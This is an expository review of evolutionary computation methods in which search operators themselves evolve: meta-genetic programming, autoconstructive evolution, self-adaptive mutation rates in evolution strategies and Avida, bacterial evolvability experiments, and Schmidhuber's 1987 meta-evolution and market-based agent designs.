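# Programs that evolve their own mutation and reproduction procedures: meta-genetic programming and autoconstructive evolution

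## How program evolution works and what it means to evolve its operators

Genetic programming (GP) is a method for finding computer programs by repeated selection and variation. It starts from a population of random programs, scores each one on a task, and makes new programs out of the better ones. Variation operators are the procedures that turn one or more parent programs into a child. The standard ones are mutation, which changes a single program at random, and crossover, which combines pieces of two. In ordinary GP, a person writes these operators before the run starts, and nothing in the run can alter them.

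Meta-genetic programming and autoconstructive evolution are both forms of meta-evolution, in which the machinery of an evolutionary search itself evolves. In meta-genetic programming, the operators form their own population, which evolves alongside the programs meant to solve the problem. In autoconstructive evolution, every program carries the code that makes its own children, so a change to a program can also change how it reproduces. Proposals for meta-evolution go back to Schmidhuber's in 1987. Some researchers want to spare human designers the work of configuring a search (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, 2016), while others hope that evolution will design the search better than people can and so solve problems that hand-written systems cannot.

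### The loop

In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, using x, random constants and the four arithmetic operations. A program's score is its total error over 21 test values of x, from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The run starts with four random programs, equivalent to x + 1 (error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7). None of them solves the problem, but some have lower errors than others, which is enough for the loop to start.

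Selection then picks parents at random, with better odds for better programs. In tournament selection, the common method, the system draws a few programs at random and takes the best as a parent. Mediocre programs still have some chance of having children, which helps prevent one early successful program from filling the population with its offspring.

The operators then act on the programs, which GP usually stores as trees, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the leaves. With each operation written before its inputs, x² + 1 is (+ 1 (* x x)), and the example's program for x + 1 is (− (+ x 1) 0). Subtree mutation picks a random point in a tree, deletes the subtree there and grows a random replacement. In the example, it replaces the 2 in (+ 2 0) with x divided by x. The child equals the constant 1, and the error drops from 17.98 to 11.0. Subtree crossover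 picks a point in each of two parents and replaces the subtree in the first with a copy of the one in the second. Here it replaces one x in (+ 1 (* x x)) with (+ x 1) from the other parent. The child, (+ 1 (* (+ x 1) x)), multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, so the run ends after one generation.

Poli and colleagues recommend populations of at least 500 programs, usually run for ten to fifty generations. They say crossover traditionally produces 90% of the children.

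Other systems store a program as a linear genome, a list of instructions that the computer executes from top to bottom. Crossover exchanges stretches of lines between two parents. In the made-up example below, r is a memory cell that holds the running result, and crossover replaces lines 3 and 4 of the first parent with line 2 of the second.

| Line | First parent | Second parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
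| 1 | r = x * x | r = x − 1 | r = x * x |
| 2 | r = r + 1 | r = r + x | r = r + 1 |
| 3 | r = r + r | r = r * x | r = r + x |
| 4 | r = r − 3 | | |
| Result | 2x² − 1 | 2x² − x | x² + x + 1 |

The child is one line shorter than its first parent and would solve the same task perfectly. Mutating a single symbol can break it. If line 2 becomes r = r * 1, the program computes x² + x, which is wrong by 1 at each of the 21 test values.

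### Bloat

Programs in GP tend to grow. Poli and colleagues define bloat as growth in program size without a significant return in fitness. Bloat slows the search because the computer has to run the extra code on every test case, and large programs may also do worse on cases not used in evolution. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) reports that the average program grew in runs on linear programs, even though the operators were as likely to remove instructions as to add them.

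Researchers have proposed several explanations for bloat but agree on none. One important group of explanations involves inactive code, which either never runs or produces output that the program discards. Mutating this code doesn't change the program's behaviour. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out in its review of the causes that the more inactive code a program has, the more likely its children are to be exactly as fit as it is. An unchanged mutation procedure can therefore have quite different effects early and late in a run. In *Probing the axioms of evolutionary algorithm design*, Altenberg (2017) concludes more generally that the way programs respond to variation may itself evolve, whatever the designer intended. If children in an experiment on evolving operators start to differ from their parents in a new way halfway through a run, the operators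 may have evolved, or the programs may simply have accumulated inactive code.

### Evolvability

Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, defined evolvability as a population's ability "to produce variants fitter than any yet existing". Similarly, the evolvability of a single program or lineage is its capacity to have children fitter than itself. The relevant measure is the upper tail of the children's fitness, meaning the share of them that beats a given mark, because their average fitness can be badly misleading.

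An operator that produces less fit children on average can still be better at finding improvements. For example, operator A might always produce a child 0.99 times as fit as its parent, while operator B produces a child 0.8 times as fit in 95% of cases and 1.3 times as fit in the other 5%, for an average of 0.825. If each operator makes 20 children, B has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, chance of producing at least one improvement, while A never produces any. If the search keeps its best program so far, B's failures waste only the time spent testing them.

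Rechenberg found the same pattern in searches over real numbers. Very small mutations help about half the time, but progress was fastest with mutations so large that only about one in five helped, because the successful ones moved the search much further. Altenberg cites this result against the intuition that a good operator should make small, safe changes.

A formal version is in Altenberg's *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995). Let F′(w) be the share of the next generation that is fitter than some level w, and R(w) the chance that a program drawn at random is fitter than w. Then

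F′(w) = R(w) + β(w) + ρ(w) · V

Here β(w) is the average advantage over random search that the current programs would have as parents if there were no selection. V is the variance in the parents' relative fitness, and ρ(w) is the slope that relates a parent pair's relative fitness to its advantage in producing children above w. Evolution beats random sampling at level w only if the last two terms add up to more than zero. The sum may not be positive, for example when one program in the space is good and all the others are equally bad. Selection will multiply the good program once the search has found it, but its altered children will be no better than programs drawn at random. For the sum to be positive, the operator must contain some knowledge of the problem, if only implicitly, and evolving the operator is an attempt to acquire that knowledge during the search.

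In many of these systems, selection acts on operators indirectly, because an operator spreads only if the descendants it produced do well. If A and B each make one child from equally fit parents, A's child wins 95% of the time. If each makes n children and only the best one counts, B wins with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half only at n = 14. With too few children per parent, selection will therefore tend to remove B, the operator that could have made progress. An operator that merely copies its parent does better still in the short run, since its child beats A's every time and B's in 95% of single-child contests. Spector and colleagues describe how the population then collapses, as a reasonably good program that makes exact clones of itself fills it with identical descendants that can only produce more of the same.

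### Where an operator can evolve

*Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) classifies adaptive systems by whether each of four properties (adaptation, selection, genetics and representation) emerges or is specified by the designer. Only adaptation emerges in a classical genetic algorithm, which evolves strings of symbols, whereas all four emerge in living things. Evolving the operators makes the genetics of a program search more emergent, as in living things. The evolving operators can be located in three different places.

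One approach is an outer search that runs whole inner searches. Dioşan and Oltean, in *Evolutionary Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*, evolve complete search procedures this way. In an earlier version that they describe, a candidate is a list of steps such as "recombine individuals 0 and 2 and store the result in place 2". The system repeats the list generation after generation on the actual problem, and the candidate's score is roughly the quality of the best solution found. Their evolved procedures performed about as well as standard ones on several well-known benchmarks, and sometimes better. The score is a sound measure because it reflects the result of a whole search, but it is slow to compute because each score requires an entire run. Dioşan and Oltean report that training earlier versions took between several hours and several days. The winning procedure also may not suit another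 problem. They start from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all search methods that know nothing about their problem perform equally well on average over all problems, so they aim for a good procedure for a particular problem.

Keeping the operators in a separate population beside the solutions avoids the nested runs. Edmonds' meta-genetic programming does this, with operators written as trees. The operators evolve while they work on the base population, the programs being evolved to solve the problem, so a single run evolves both. But operators are hard to score because they don't solve the problem themselves. An operator has to be scored by the children it makes, and their quality also depends on the parents it happened to receive. Small samples make the scores even less reliable. After 20 children, operator B from the example above still has a 36% chance of having produced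 no successes.

The operator can also be part of each solution, as in autoconstructive evolution, of which Pushpop is an early example. The operator then needs no score of its own. Children inherit the code for reproduction along with the code for the problem, and selection acts on the reproductive code only indirectly. Spector and colleagues call this arguably more biological than the other approaches, since organisms also carry some of the machinery that varies their offspring. The drawback is that the two kinds of code survive or die out together, so a program with excellent reproductive code may never become a parent if its answer to the problem is poor.

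### What varies the operators?

If operators evolve, an operator must vary them. That operator could also be evolved by one at a higher level, and so on without end. Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal has levels of this kind.

The simplest way to avoid an endless series of evolving levels is to fix the top level by hand. In Dioşan and Oltean's system, the outer search has a fixed population size and fixed rates of mutation and crossover. This works, but a hand-written operator still modifies the evolving ones, and nothing in the system can correct that operator if it is bad at producing good search procedures.

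Alternatively, operators written as programs can take other operators as input, so a population of them can in principle vary itself without a higher level of operators. In autoconstructive evolution, the code that builds a child also builds the child's reproductive code. Each program's way of reproducing therefore derives from its parent's, going back to the random programs of the first generation. This avoids the regress of levels, but it doesn't guarantee that the first generation contains anything worth inheriting.

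Even a closed loop has parts that do not evolve. Spector and colleagues note that the designer of an autoconstructive system still decides, among other things, which instructions programs may use to alter their offspring, what access they have to other programs, and how to prevent cloning. An evolved operator can only combine the instructions supplied, so a poor instruction set limits every operator built from it.

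### What a fair test needs

To judge whether evolving the operators helped, we need to compare them with fixed operators, first making sure that both get the same computing budget. Poli and colleagues estimate the running time of a GP experiment by multiplying the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of test cases. With 50 generations, 500 programs, 50 instructions per program and 21 test cases, one run executes about 26 million instructions. An outer search that scores 400 operators with one run each executes about 10.5 billion. The fixed operator it is compared with should therefore also get 400 runs. With that many runs, a fixed operator that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The estimate leaves out the time needed to run the evolved operators, which are also programs.

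Both sides of a comparison also need to use the same selection method. Lexicase selection chooses a parent by filtering the population through the test cases one at a time in random order. Spector and colleagues report that it does significantly better than tournament selection on many kinds of problems, so a system that adopts it along with evolving operators may owe its improvement to either. Their own system introduced several new components at once, and they say they do not know which of these produced its successes.

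Chance strongly affects the outcome of any one run. Suppose one operator has a true success rate of 50% and another has 30%. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference between their observed success rates is about 21 percentage points, roughly as large as the 20-point difference itself. With 100 runs each, it is about 7. Spector and colleagues compare single successful runs with and without autoconstruction, and rightly call those data anecdotal. Such runs can show what an evolving operator did, but not that it found solutions more often.

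The fixed operators used for comparison must also be good ones. The traditional mix, which is nearly all crossover, is a weak standard on some problems. Poli and colleagues cite work by Chellapilla in which a combination of six mutation operators beat previously published GP results on four simple problems, and work by Luke and Spector in which the ranking of crossover and mutation depended on both the problem and the details of the system. An evolved operator that beats the traditional mix may therefore only be better than a poor choice of settings. Even standard GP could outperform the early autoconstructive systems. This did not surprise Spector and colleagues, because the standard systems started with operators designed by people, while the autoconstructive systems had to evolve and retain their own.

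## The simplest case: organisms that evolve their own mutation rate

In the simplest operator that can evolve, only one number can change. In an organism or a program, this number is usually a mutation rate, the chance that a symbol changes during copying. In a search over real numbers, it is a step size, which sets how much a child typically differs from its parent. The designer fixes the rest of the mutation procedure, so it is fairly easy to see how selection affects the number.

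### Step sizes that travel with the solution

Evolution strategies evolve solutions that are lists of real numbers. Rechenberg's early version adjusted the step size by a fixed rule, increasing it when more than a fifth of recent mutations were improvements and reducing it when fewer were. As Rudolph (2001) recounts in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, Schwefel then made the step size part of each individual's genome and replaced the fixed rule with random changes. This made the step size self-adaptive, meaning that it mutates and undergoes selection along with its solution.

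Omeradzic and Beyer (2024), in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies*, give the standard rule. Each child first draws its own step size and then uses it to mutate the solution:

σ′ = σ · exp(τ · z)

y′ = y + σ′ · (z₁, …, z_N)

Here y is the parent's list of N numbers, σ is the parent's step size, and z and z₁ to z_N are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant τ controls how quickly the step size can change, and its usual value is 1/√(2N). With N = 20, τ is about 0.16, so a typical draw multiplies or divides the step size by about 1.17.

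The system then ranks the children by the quality of their solutions and averages the solutions and step sizes of the best ones to get the next parent. It never scores the step sizes themselves, so selection acts on them only indirectly, through the solutions they produce. Suppose the task is to minimise the squared distance to a target in 20 dimensions, and the parent is at distance 1, so its error is 1. A child with a step size of 0.4 will have an error of 4.2 on average, and a child with a step size of 0.6 an error of 8.2. Both steps are too long, but most of the best children will be ones that drew shorter steps, so mostly their step sizes will go into the average.

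Omeradzic and Beyer derive an approximate formula for the expected relative change in the step size over one generation, which holds for large populations and small τ:

ψ ≈ τ² · (1/2 − c · σE′/D + e · σD′/D)

E is the average change in error that mutation causes, D is the standard deviation of that change, and E′ and D′ are the rates at which they grow with σ. The second term lowers the step size when longer steps make children worse on average, and the third raises it when longer steps make children more varied. The constants c and e depend on how strict selection is. If the best half of the children become parents, e is zero and variety has no effect. If only the best tenth do, c is about 1.8 and e about 2.2, so variety has a large effect. Glickman and Sycara (1998), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, had already reported a relationship between the strength of selection and the size of self-adapted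 mutation rates.

The remaining term, 1/2, arises because exp(τz) is slightly greater than 1 on average, so step sizes drift upward even when selection favors no particular step size. Researchers have usually regarded this drift as helpful because it carries a search off flat ground, but Omeradzic and Beyer found that it can also stop a search. They used the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular bumps, with 20 dimensions and 2,000 children per generation. In all 100 runs with the standard hand-written rule, the step size settled at a constant level that was too large for the search to close in on the global optimum. When they replaced exp(τz) with 1 + τz, which averages exactly 1, all 100 runs reached it. With bumps packed more tightly, the new rule failed because the steps shrank until the search settled in a local optimum.

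### The advantage of copying exactly

Too little variation is a more common failure than too much, because selection often removes variation altogether. Suppose two lineages start with equal size and fitness. One copies itself exactly. The other mutates half its children, and 90% of those mutants die. In each generation the mutating lineage keeps the unmutated half of its children and a tenth of the rest, so its size relative to the copying lineage is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After ten generations, its relative size has fallen from 1 to 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025.

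The mutating lineage can survive only if it soon produces an improvement. If each lineage starts with 1,000 members and the copying one stays at that size, the mutating lineage will make about 1,100 mutants before it disappears. Its chance of finding an improvement is about two-thirds if one mutant in 1,000 is an improvement, and about 1% if one in 100,000 is.

The improvement also has to be large. The mutant inherits its parent's mutation rate and still loses 45% of its children, so it must reproduce about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as fast as the copying lineage to keep up. With a twofold gain, it would slowly win, growing by a factor of 1.1 per generation. But a descendant that kept the gain and stopped mutating would grow by a factor of 2 and quickly displace its mutating relatives. A high mutation rate can therefore spread by producing a useful mutation and then disappear.

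Both steps occur in bacteria. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years*, a review of research highlights, explains that genes for very high mutation rates spread by hitchhiking on beneficial mutations, such as those for antibiotic resistance. Over the longer term, bacteria with these genes accumulate damage and compete less well. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, six of twelve *E. coli* populations in a long-running experiment evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and most of the fast-mutating lineages later evolved lower rates.

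### Evolved against fixed rates in Avida

Avida is a software world whose organisms are small programs that copy themselves, one instruction at a time, and compete for space and processor time. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used Avida to test whether evolution would find the best mutation rate. Each run started with 3,600 identical organisms, 100 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. Each of 77 logic functions that an organism evolved to perform doubled its processing speed, so it reproduced faster.

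The group first tried 15 fixed rates between 0.00001 and 10 mutations per genome per generation, running each fifty times for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6. They then let the rate evolve by a rule much like the one in evolution strategies, in which half of all replications multiplied the rate by a random factor close to 1. In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell to the optimum and then kept falling. In populations that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed below a hundredth of the optimum. On a log10 scale, final fitness averaged 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 for the populations that started high and 1.23 for those that started low.

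The fixed rate had an advantage in this comparison because it took 750 runs to identify. However, the populations that started with high mutation rates failed because they lost a good rate they had already found.

Clune and colleagues also had organisms with the best long-term mutation rate compete directly against organisms that were identical except that they never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with rates of 1.0 and 2.2 also won all their competitions against those with the best long-term rate, but took up to 800 generations. In the fixed-rate runs, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness until about generation 50, and the best long-term rate took the lead only around generation 230. The non-mutating organisms had therefore won before the advantage of mutating could appear.

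The researchers suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was responsible. A fitness landscape is like a map on which each point is a possible genome and the height is its fitness. A smooth landscape rises steadily toward a peak. On a rugged one, valleys separate the peaks, and a lineage has to produce worse organisms before it can produce better ones. To vary the ruggedness, the researchers built a simpler world in which a genome had ten sites and fitness depended only on how many copies of one key instruction it contained. The instruction was useful in one season and harmful in the next, and the seasons changed every 300 generations. The researchers could add a valley by giving organisms with an intermediate number of copies the lowest fitness.

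The evolving populations did slightly better than populations with the best of 100 fixed rates when there was no valley or a narrow one, because they could adjust their mutation rate during the run. They did far worse when the valley was wider. The best fixed rate rose as the valley widened, since a lineage needs more mutations to cross a wider valley, but the evolved rate fell, eventually by orders of magnitude.

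Further contests traced the cause to selection against mutation before a lineage first crosses a fitness valley. On a landscape with a valley three steps wide, organisms with the best rate, 0.24, competed with others at 0.06 for one season. When everyone started on the lower peak, the better rate took over in 149 of 250 runs and the lower rate in 24, with no winner in the rest. When one organism with the better rate started on the far side of the valley, its lineage took over in 242 runs and the lower rate never did. The process reinforces itself, because a lower rate delays the crossing and gives an even lower rate time to spread.

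Changing how often the mutation rate itself mutated, over four orders of magnitude, affected only how quickly the rate reached its low final level. Clune and colleagues conclude that high fixed rates will often beat self-adaptive ones on complex problems. They argue that earlier successes with self-adaptation came from simple test problems with smooth fitness landscapes. Their organisms reproduced asexually, which should have helped high rates spread, because sexual recombination separates a gene that raises the mutation rate from the good mutations it caused. Ordinary GP lacks this help because it uses crossover heavily.

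### Why waiting longer may not be enough

Engineers had run into the same problem. In *Reasons for premature convergence of self-adapting mutation rates*, Glickman and Sycara (2000) describe a case where self-adapting rates quickly dropped too low to be effective and brought the search to a halt. They identify three conditions that can cause this, one of which involves what they call implicit self-adaptation. They argue more broadly that a population search strongly favours solutions whose mutated children are also good. In GP, the inactive code described earlier can have this effect.

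Rudolph proved that a search that has slowed down may never escape a local optimum, even with unlimited time. His proof concerns a search that keeps one solution and replaces it only with a better one. The search multiplies its step size by a constant above 1 after each improvement and by a constant below 1 after each failure. It starts in a region around a local optimum, and everything better lies in a separate region that it can reach only with a single long jump.

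Each failed jump shortens the steps and makes the next jump less likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of escape is 10% on the first attempt and halves after each failure. The chance of never escaping is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which approaches about 0.81. With a constant 10% chance, the search would escape within 50 attempts more than 99% of the time. In general, escape is not certain if the chances of success fall fast enough that their sum over infinitely many attempts is finite. Rudolph showed that repeated shortening has this effect for normally distributed mutations, and even for the Cauchy distribution, which produces very long jumps much more often.

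The proof does not cover the exp(τz) rule, under which step sizes can also grow by chance. Rudolph saw no obvious reason why other forms of self-adaptation should be safe, but left the question open. He suggested adding an occasional mutation of fixed size to the adaptive ones. This keeps a minimum chance of escape with little overhead, but the size of the added mutations does not evolve. Setting a lower limit on the step size is less satisfactory, because a limit high enough to keep the search exploring early on may prevent it from fine-tuning the solution later.

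### Environments that keep changing

If low mutation rates evolve because improvements are too rare, then a steady supply of possible improvements should keep rates higher. A changing environment can provide that supply, because a population adapted to the old conditions has room to improve under the new ones. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes this effect in Earl and Deem's model of protein evolution, where selection favoured larger mutational changes when the fitness landscape shifted faster or further.

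Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used Avida populations of up to 22,500 organisms. The environment had two states, each rewarding tasks that the other penalised. In some runs the state never changed, and in others it switched about every 3, 30 or 300 generations. In another group of runs, the system picked a random set of rewarded tasks about every 30 generations. The runs lasted about 30,000 generations, and mutation rates could evolve from three starting values.

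In a constant environment, mutation rates that started at 0.001 per instruction fell to a median of 0.000007. When the environment switched every 30 generations, they ended at 0.0009, more than a hundred times higher. Rates that started at 0.0001 ended at a median of 0.000016 in the constant environment and 0.00019 in the switching one. Random changes every 30 generations also kept rates high, but when the environment switched every 3 generations, rates fell much as they did in a constant environment. Presumably, 3 generations is too little time for a lineage to acquire a useful mutation and benefit from it before the rewards change again.

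To test whether the surviving mutation rates were useful, the group moved the evolved organisms to a new environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Descendants of the original ancestor learned a median of 30 of them. Organisms from the 30-generation regime learned about 42, and those from the 3-generation regime about 18. The researchers then transplanted mutation rates between organisms, which separated the effect of the rate from that of the organism carrying it more clearly than most experiments on evolving operators do. Organisms that had evolved at a fixed rate showed the same differences when given the evolved rates, and the differences disappeared when organisms with evolved rates were given the ancestral rate.

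Another kind of evolvability appeared even when the mutation rate stayed fixed. For the most common genome at the end of each run, the group made every possible mutant with one or two changes, over three million in all, and counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite state. The median was about 45,800 when the environment switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it switched every 300, and 1 when it stayed constant. In the switching environments, genomes had evolved so that a small change could convert one set of tasks into the other. This helped only in environments the population had already experienced, whereas a higher mutation rate helped in new ones.

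Kumawat and colleagues' findings conflict less with earlier work than they seem to. They contrast their results with work in which evolution failed to optimise mutation rates in simple environments, but Clune and colleagues also tried Avida environments with periodic changes and still got rates below the optimum. The comparisons also differed. Clune and colleagues compared the fitness of evolving populations with that of populations at the best fixed rate, while Kumawat and colleagues mainly compared rates across environments. The newer results are good evidence that change can keep mutation rates from collapsing, but weaker evidence that evolution finds the best rate, since the mutation rates of populations with different starting rates still differed about fivefold at the end.

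### Selection among lineages

Another way to favour variability is to let whole lineages compete on it. Barnett, Meister and Rainey did this in a three-year experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, reported in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). The bacterium can mutate between a form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its liquid, and a form that makes no cellulose. They started each lineage from a single mat-forming cell. After six days, a sample had to contain the other form. They used one colony of that form to start the next culture, which had three days to produce the mat-forming form again.

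A lineage that missed a deadline died, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. A lineage that always copies itself exactly, without mutation, cannot change form, so it dies at the first deadline however fast its cells grow. The rules against clones in autoconstructive systems work in a similar way.

The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. In two groups, the winning lineage had lost a gene for DNA repair, which raised its mutation rate 300- or 350-fold across the whole genome. One group went extinct at the 48th switch. In the fourth group, the overall mutation rate did not change, but one short stretch of DNA evolved to mutate about 10,000 times as often as before.

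This stretch was a seven-letter sequence in a gene that controls cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the sequence garbles everything after it and switches the gene off. Losing the copy, or gaining two more to make 21 extra letters, switches it on again. Repeated sequences are also prone to copying errors that add or remove repeats, so each extra copy makes the next switch more likely. Once lineages began to switch this way, the share that died at each deadline fell from 26% to 10%.

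The switch evolved through a long series of mutations, each of which helped immediately by moving the lineage to the form it needed. Some of these mutations made the cell read the gene more often, which incidentally made copying errors there more frequent. This answers part of the usual objection to selection for evolvability, that its benefits come too late to protect the genes responsible. In this experiment the genes spread because of their immediate benefit, and their lineages then differed in how easily they could change again.

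The researchers then made the test harder, with 32 lineages, populations a thirtieth of the size and a deadline every 24 hours. Each founder had one extra copy of the sequence. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing that copy died at the next deadline. After ten switches the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and expect such strict selection to be rare in nature, though bacteria that must repeatedly evade an immune system may face something like it. The experiment depended on lineages dying and being replaced, and without replacement all four groups would have gone extinct early. Only one of the four evolved the targeted switch, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *Evolvability, observed*, Akst reports a related finding from a long-term *E. coli* experiment without enforced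 deadlines, where the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

### Scoring a rate by its best child

A designer can also stop relying on indirect selection and score the mutation rate itself. Kumar, Miikkulainen, Liu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*. They keep the solutions and the step sizes in two separate populations. In each generation, the system does the following:

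1. It keeps the best solution unchanged and picks parents for the others from the top of the population.
2. It divides these parents into equal groups, gives each group one step size, and mutates every parent with its group's step size.
3. It scores each step size by the largest improvement that any child in its group made on its own parent.
4. It keeps the best step size unchanged, picks parents for the rest from the highest-scoring ones, and multiplies each by a random factor.

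The important choice is to use the largest improvement in step 3 rather than the average. The table shows the difference for the earlier problem with 20 dimensions and a parent at distance 1 from the target. It gives approximate changes in error for groups of ten children, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Step size | Average change | Best change of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
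| 0.08 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.13 |

The best step size is around 0.08 when judged by the best child but zero when judged by the average child, so selecting on the average would bring the system to a standstill. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that some positive step size always scores better than zero when judged by the best child. Any smooth slope looks straight over a very short distance, so small steps are as likely to go down as up, and the average change is about zero. But the best of several such steps goes down on average, by an amount proportional to the step size.

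On six standard test functions with up to 1,000 dimensions, the method beat ordinary self-adaptation and the other practical methods in almost every case, with the same number of evaluations. Its step sizes also stayed close to those of a procedure that needed much more computation because it repeatedly ran the search 100 generations ahead to see which step size worked best. Scoring step sizes by the average change lowered performance, as did preventing the original set of step sizes from evolving, so both parts of the design contributed. Each result is an average of only five runs.

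Performance also depends on the size of the groups. With a single group, the method uses a fixed step size, and with one child per group it resembles ordinary self-adaptation. Performance fell sharply toward either extreme, and the paper suggests making the number of groups about the square root of the population size. Groups need to be larger when successes are rare, as in the earlier comparison of operators A and B.

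The method did worse than Rechenberg's old one-fifth rule on two image-classification tasks. It also failed on MountainCar, a control task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, presumably because nearly every attempt earned the same reward, which left no basis for comparing step sizes.

The proof does not cover the case that concerned Rudolph, because it assumes that the solutions are still on a slope. At the bottom of a local optimum every short step leads upward, so a step size of zero again scores best unless a child happens to jump out of the basin. A population of programs has no such slope, since changing one symbol may do nothing or may break the program. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not extend to program operators, though scoring them by their best child can still be sensible, and earlier researchers had scored whole operators this way.

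## Schmidhuber's 1987 meta-evolution and his later test for keeping a self-modification

As a student in Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving the mutation procedure itself, rather than just a step size inside a procedure that a person wrote. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), starts from the claim that no small set of algorithms can capture learning, because a learner needs many strategies for different contexts. He wanted a system to treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. The second problem can be treated the same way, and the thesis contains two designs for doing so repeatedly.

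### Genetic programming applied to itself

The first design grew out of a project in which Schmidhuber, Dickmanns and Winklhofer used a genetic algorithm to evolve Prolog programs. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber (1994) recalls that he soon wanted something better than the project's trivial mutation and crossover, and that he called his solution meta-evolution.

The bottom level of meta-evolution is an ordinary population of programs for the task. Programs in the population above it, the meta-level, modify the bottom-level programs to produce their children. A third population, the meta-meta-level, modifies the meta-level programs, and so on. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, describes this as genetic programming applied to itself.

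Only the bottom level works on the task directly. Each higher level is rewarded for the performance of the level below it, so a modifier scores well if its children do well on the task, and a third-level program scores well if its modifiers do. Scoring a program therefore takes more tests at each higher level. If a reliable score takes 20 children, one modifier needs 20 tests on the task, one third-level program needs 400 and one fourth-level program needs 8,000.

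Schmidhuber calls the hierarchy "potentially infinite" and gives no rule for where it should stop. A real computer can run only a finite number of levels, so a hand-written operator would have to vary the top population unless that population varied itself, as Edmonds later allowed in *Meta-Genetic Programming*. Schmidhuber found the explicit levels unnatural and tried to collapse them into one in his second design.

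### Agents that pay each other

The second design is a market of simple agents that bid for the right to act. Schmidhuber called such systems prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms, or PSALMs. They generalise the bucket brigade, John Holland's method for rewarding rules that set up a later success.

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, describes the bucket brigade, in which each rule has a strength that serves as its money. A rule bids based on its strength whenever its condition holds. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them and created the opportunity. When an action earns an external reward, the rules active at that moment receive it. New rules replace those that go bankrupt.

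Suppose rule A opens a door and rule B then moves through it to a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength each round. In the first round, A gives up 10 and receives 10 from B, while B gives up 10 and receives 50. A still has 100, but B now has 140, so B gives A 14 in the second round and A rises to 104. After the third round, A has about 111. Both strengths eventually approach 500, where each rule gives up 50 and receives 50 per round. A never receives the reward directly, but it gains strength from the reward through B's bids.

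According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Schmidhuber improved on Holland's bucket brigade by letting agents set their own bids and by conserving credit. In Holland's system credit can appear out of nothing, which may cause inflation, while in Schmidhuber's PSALMs the total changes only through consumption and external rewards. PSALM agents can also build, connect and modify other agents and transfer credit to them. They are supposed to learn how to distribute credit, whereas the bucket brigade fixes this in advance.

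Conserving credit left other loopholes. In a version called PSALM3, agents could steal money and use it in ways that did not help the system as a whole. A thief can prosper under such rules much as an exact copier can in an evolving population. Baum's later Hayek machine enforces property rights, so the agent that owns the right to act sells it to the highest bidder.

Even so, new agents can disrupt a working market. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a version of the Hayek machine and gave it five hand-written agents that together solve a block-stacking task of any size. The system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. When they let agents produce offspring, progress became much slower even without mutation, probably because the new agents always won the auctions. Without the hand-written agents, the system typically reached stacks of five blocks and then stopped improving.

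### What Schmidhuber built in 1987

The Prolog project had evolved programs for simple tasks, so a working version of the bottom level existed. Schmidhuber describes the levels above it only as an algorithmic scheme. For the second design, he implemented a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to become organised.

In the abstract of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber reports a few results from this language and says they do not show concrete cases of self-reference. He adds that the computers of the time were clearly too weak to make meaningful self-reference likely within a reasonable time. He describes the thesis as more of an inspiration than a practical guide, and mentions no experiments with meta-evolution.

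Schmidhuber later made a larger claim for the thesis, calling it the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" in his slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*. He contrasts it with I. J. Good's informal remarks in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. The contrast is fair, since Good offered no algorithm and the thesis contains two designs.

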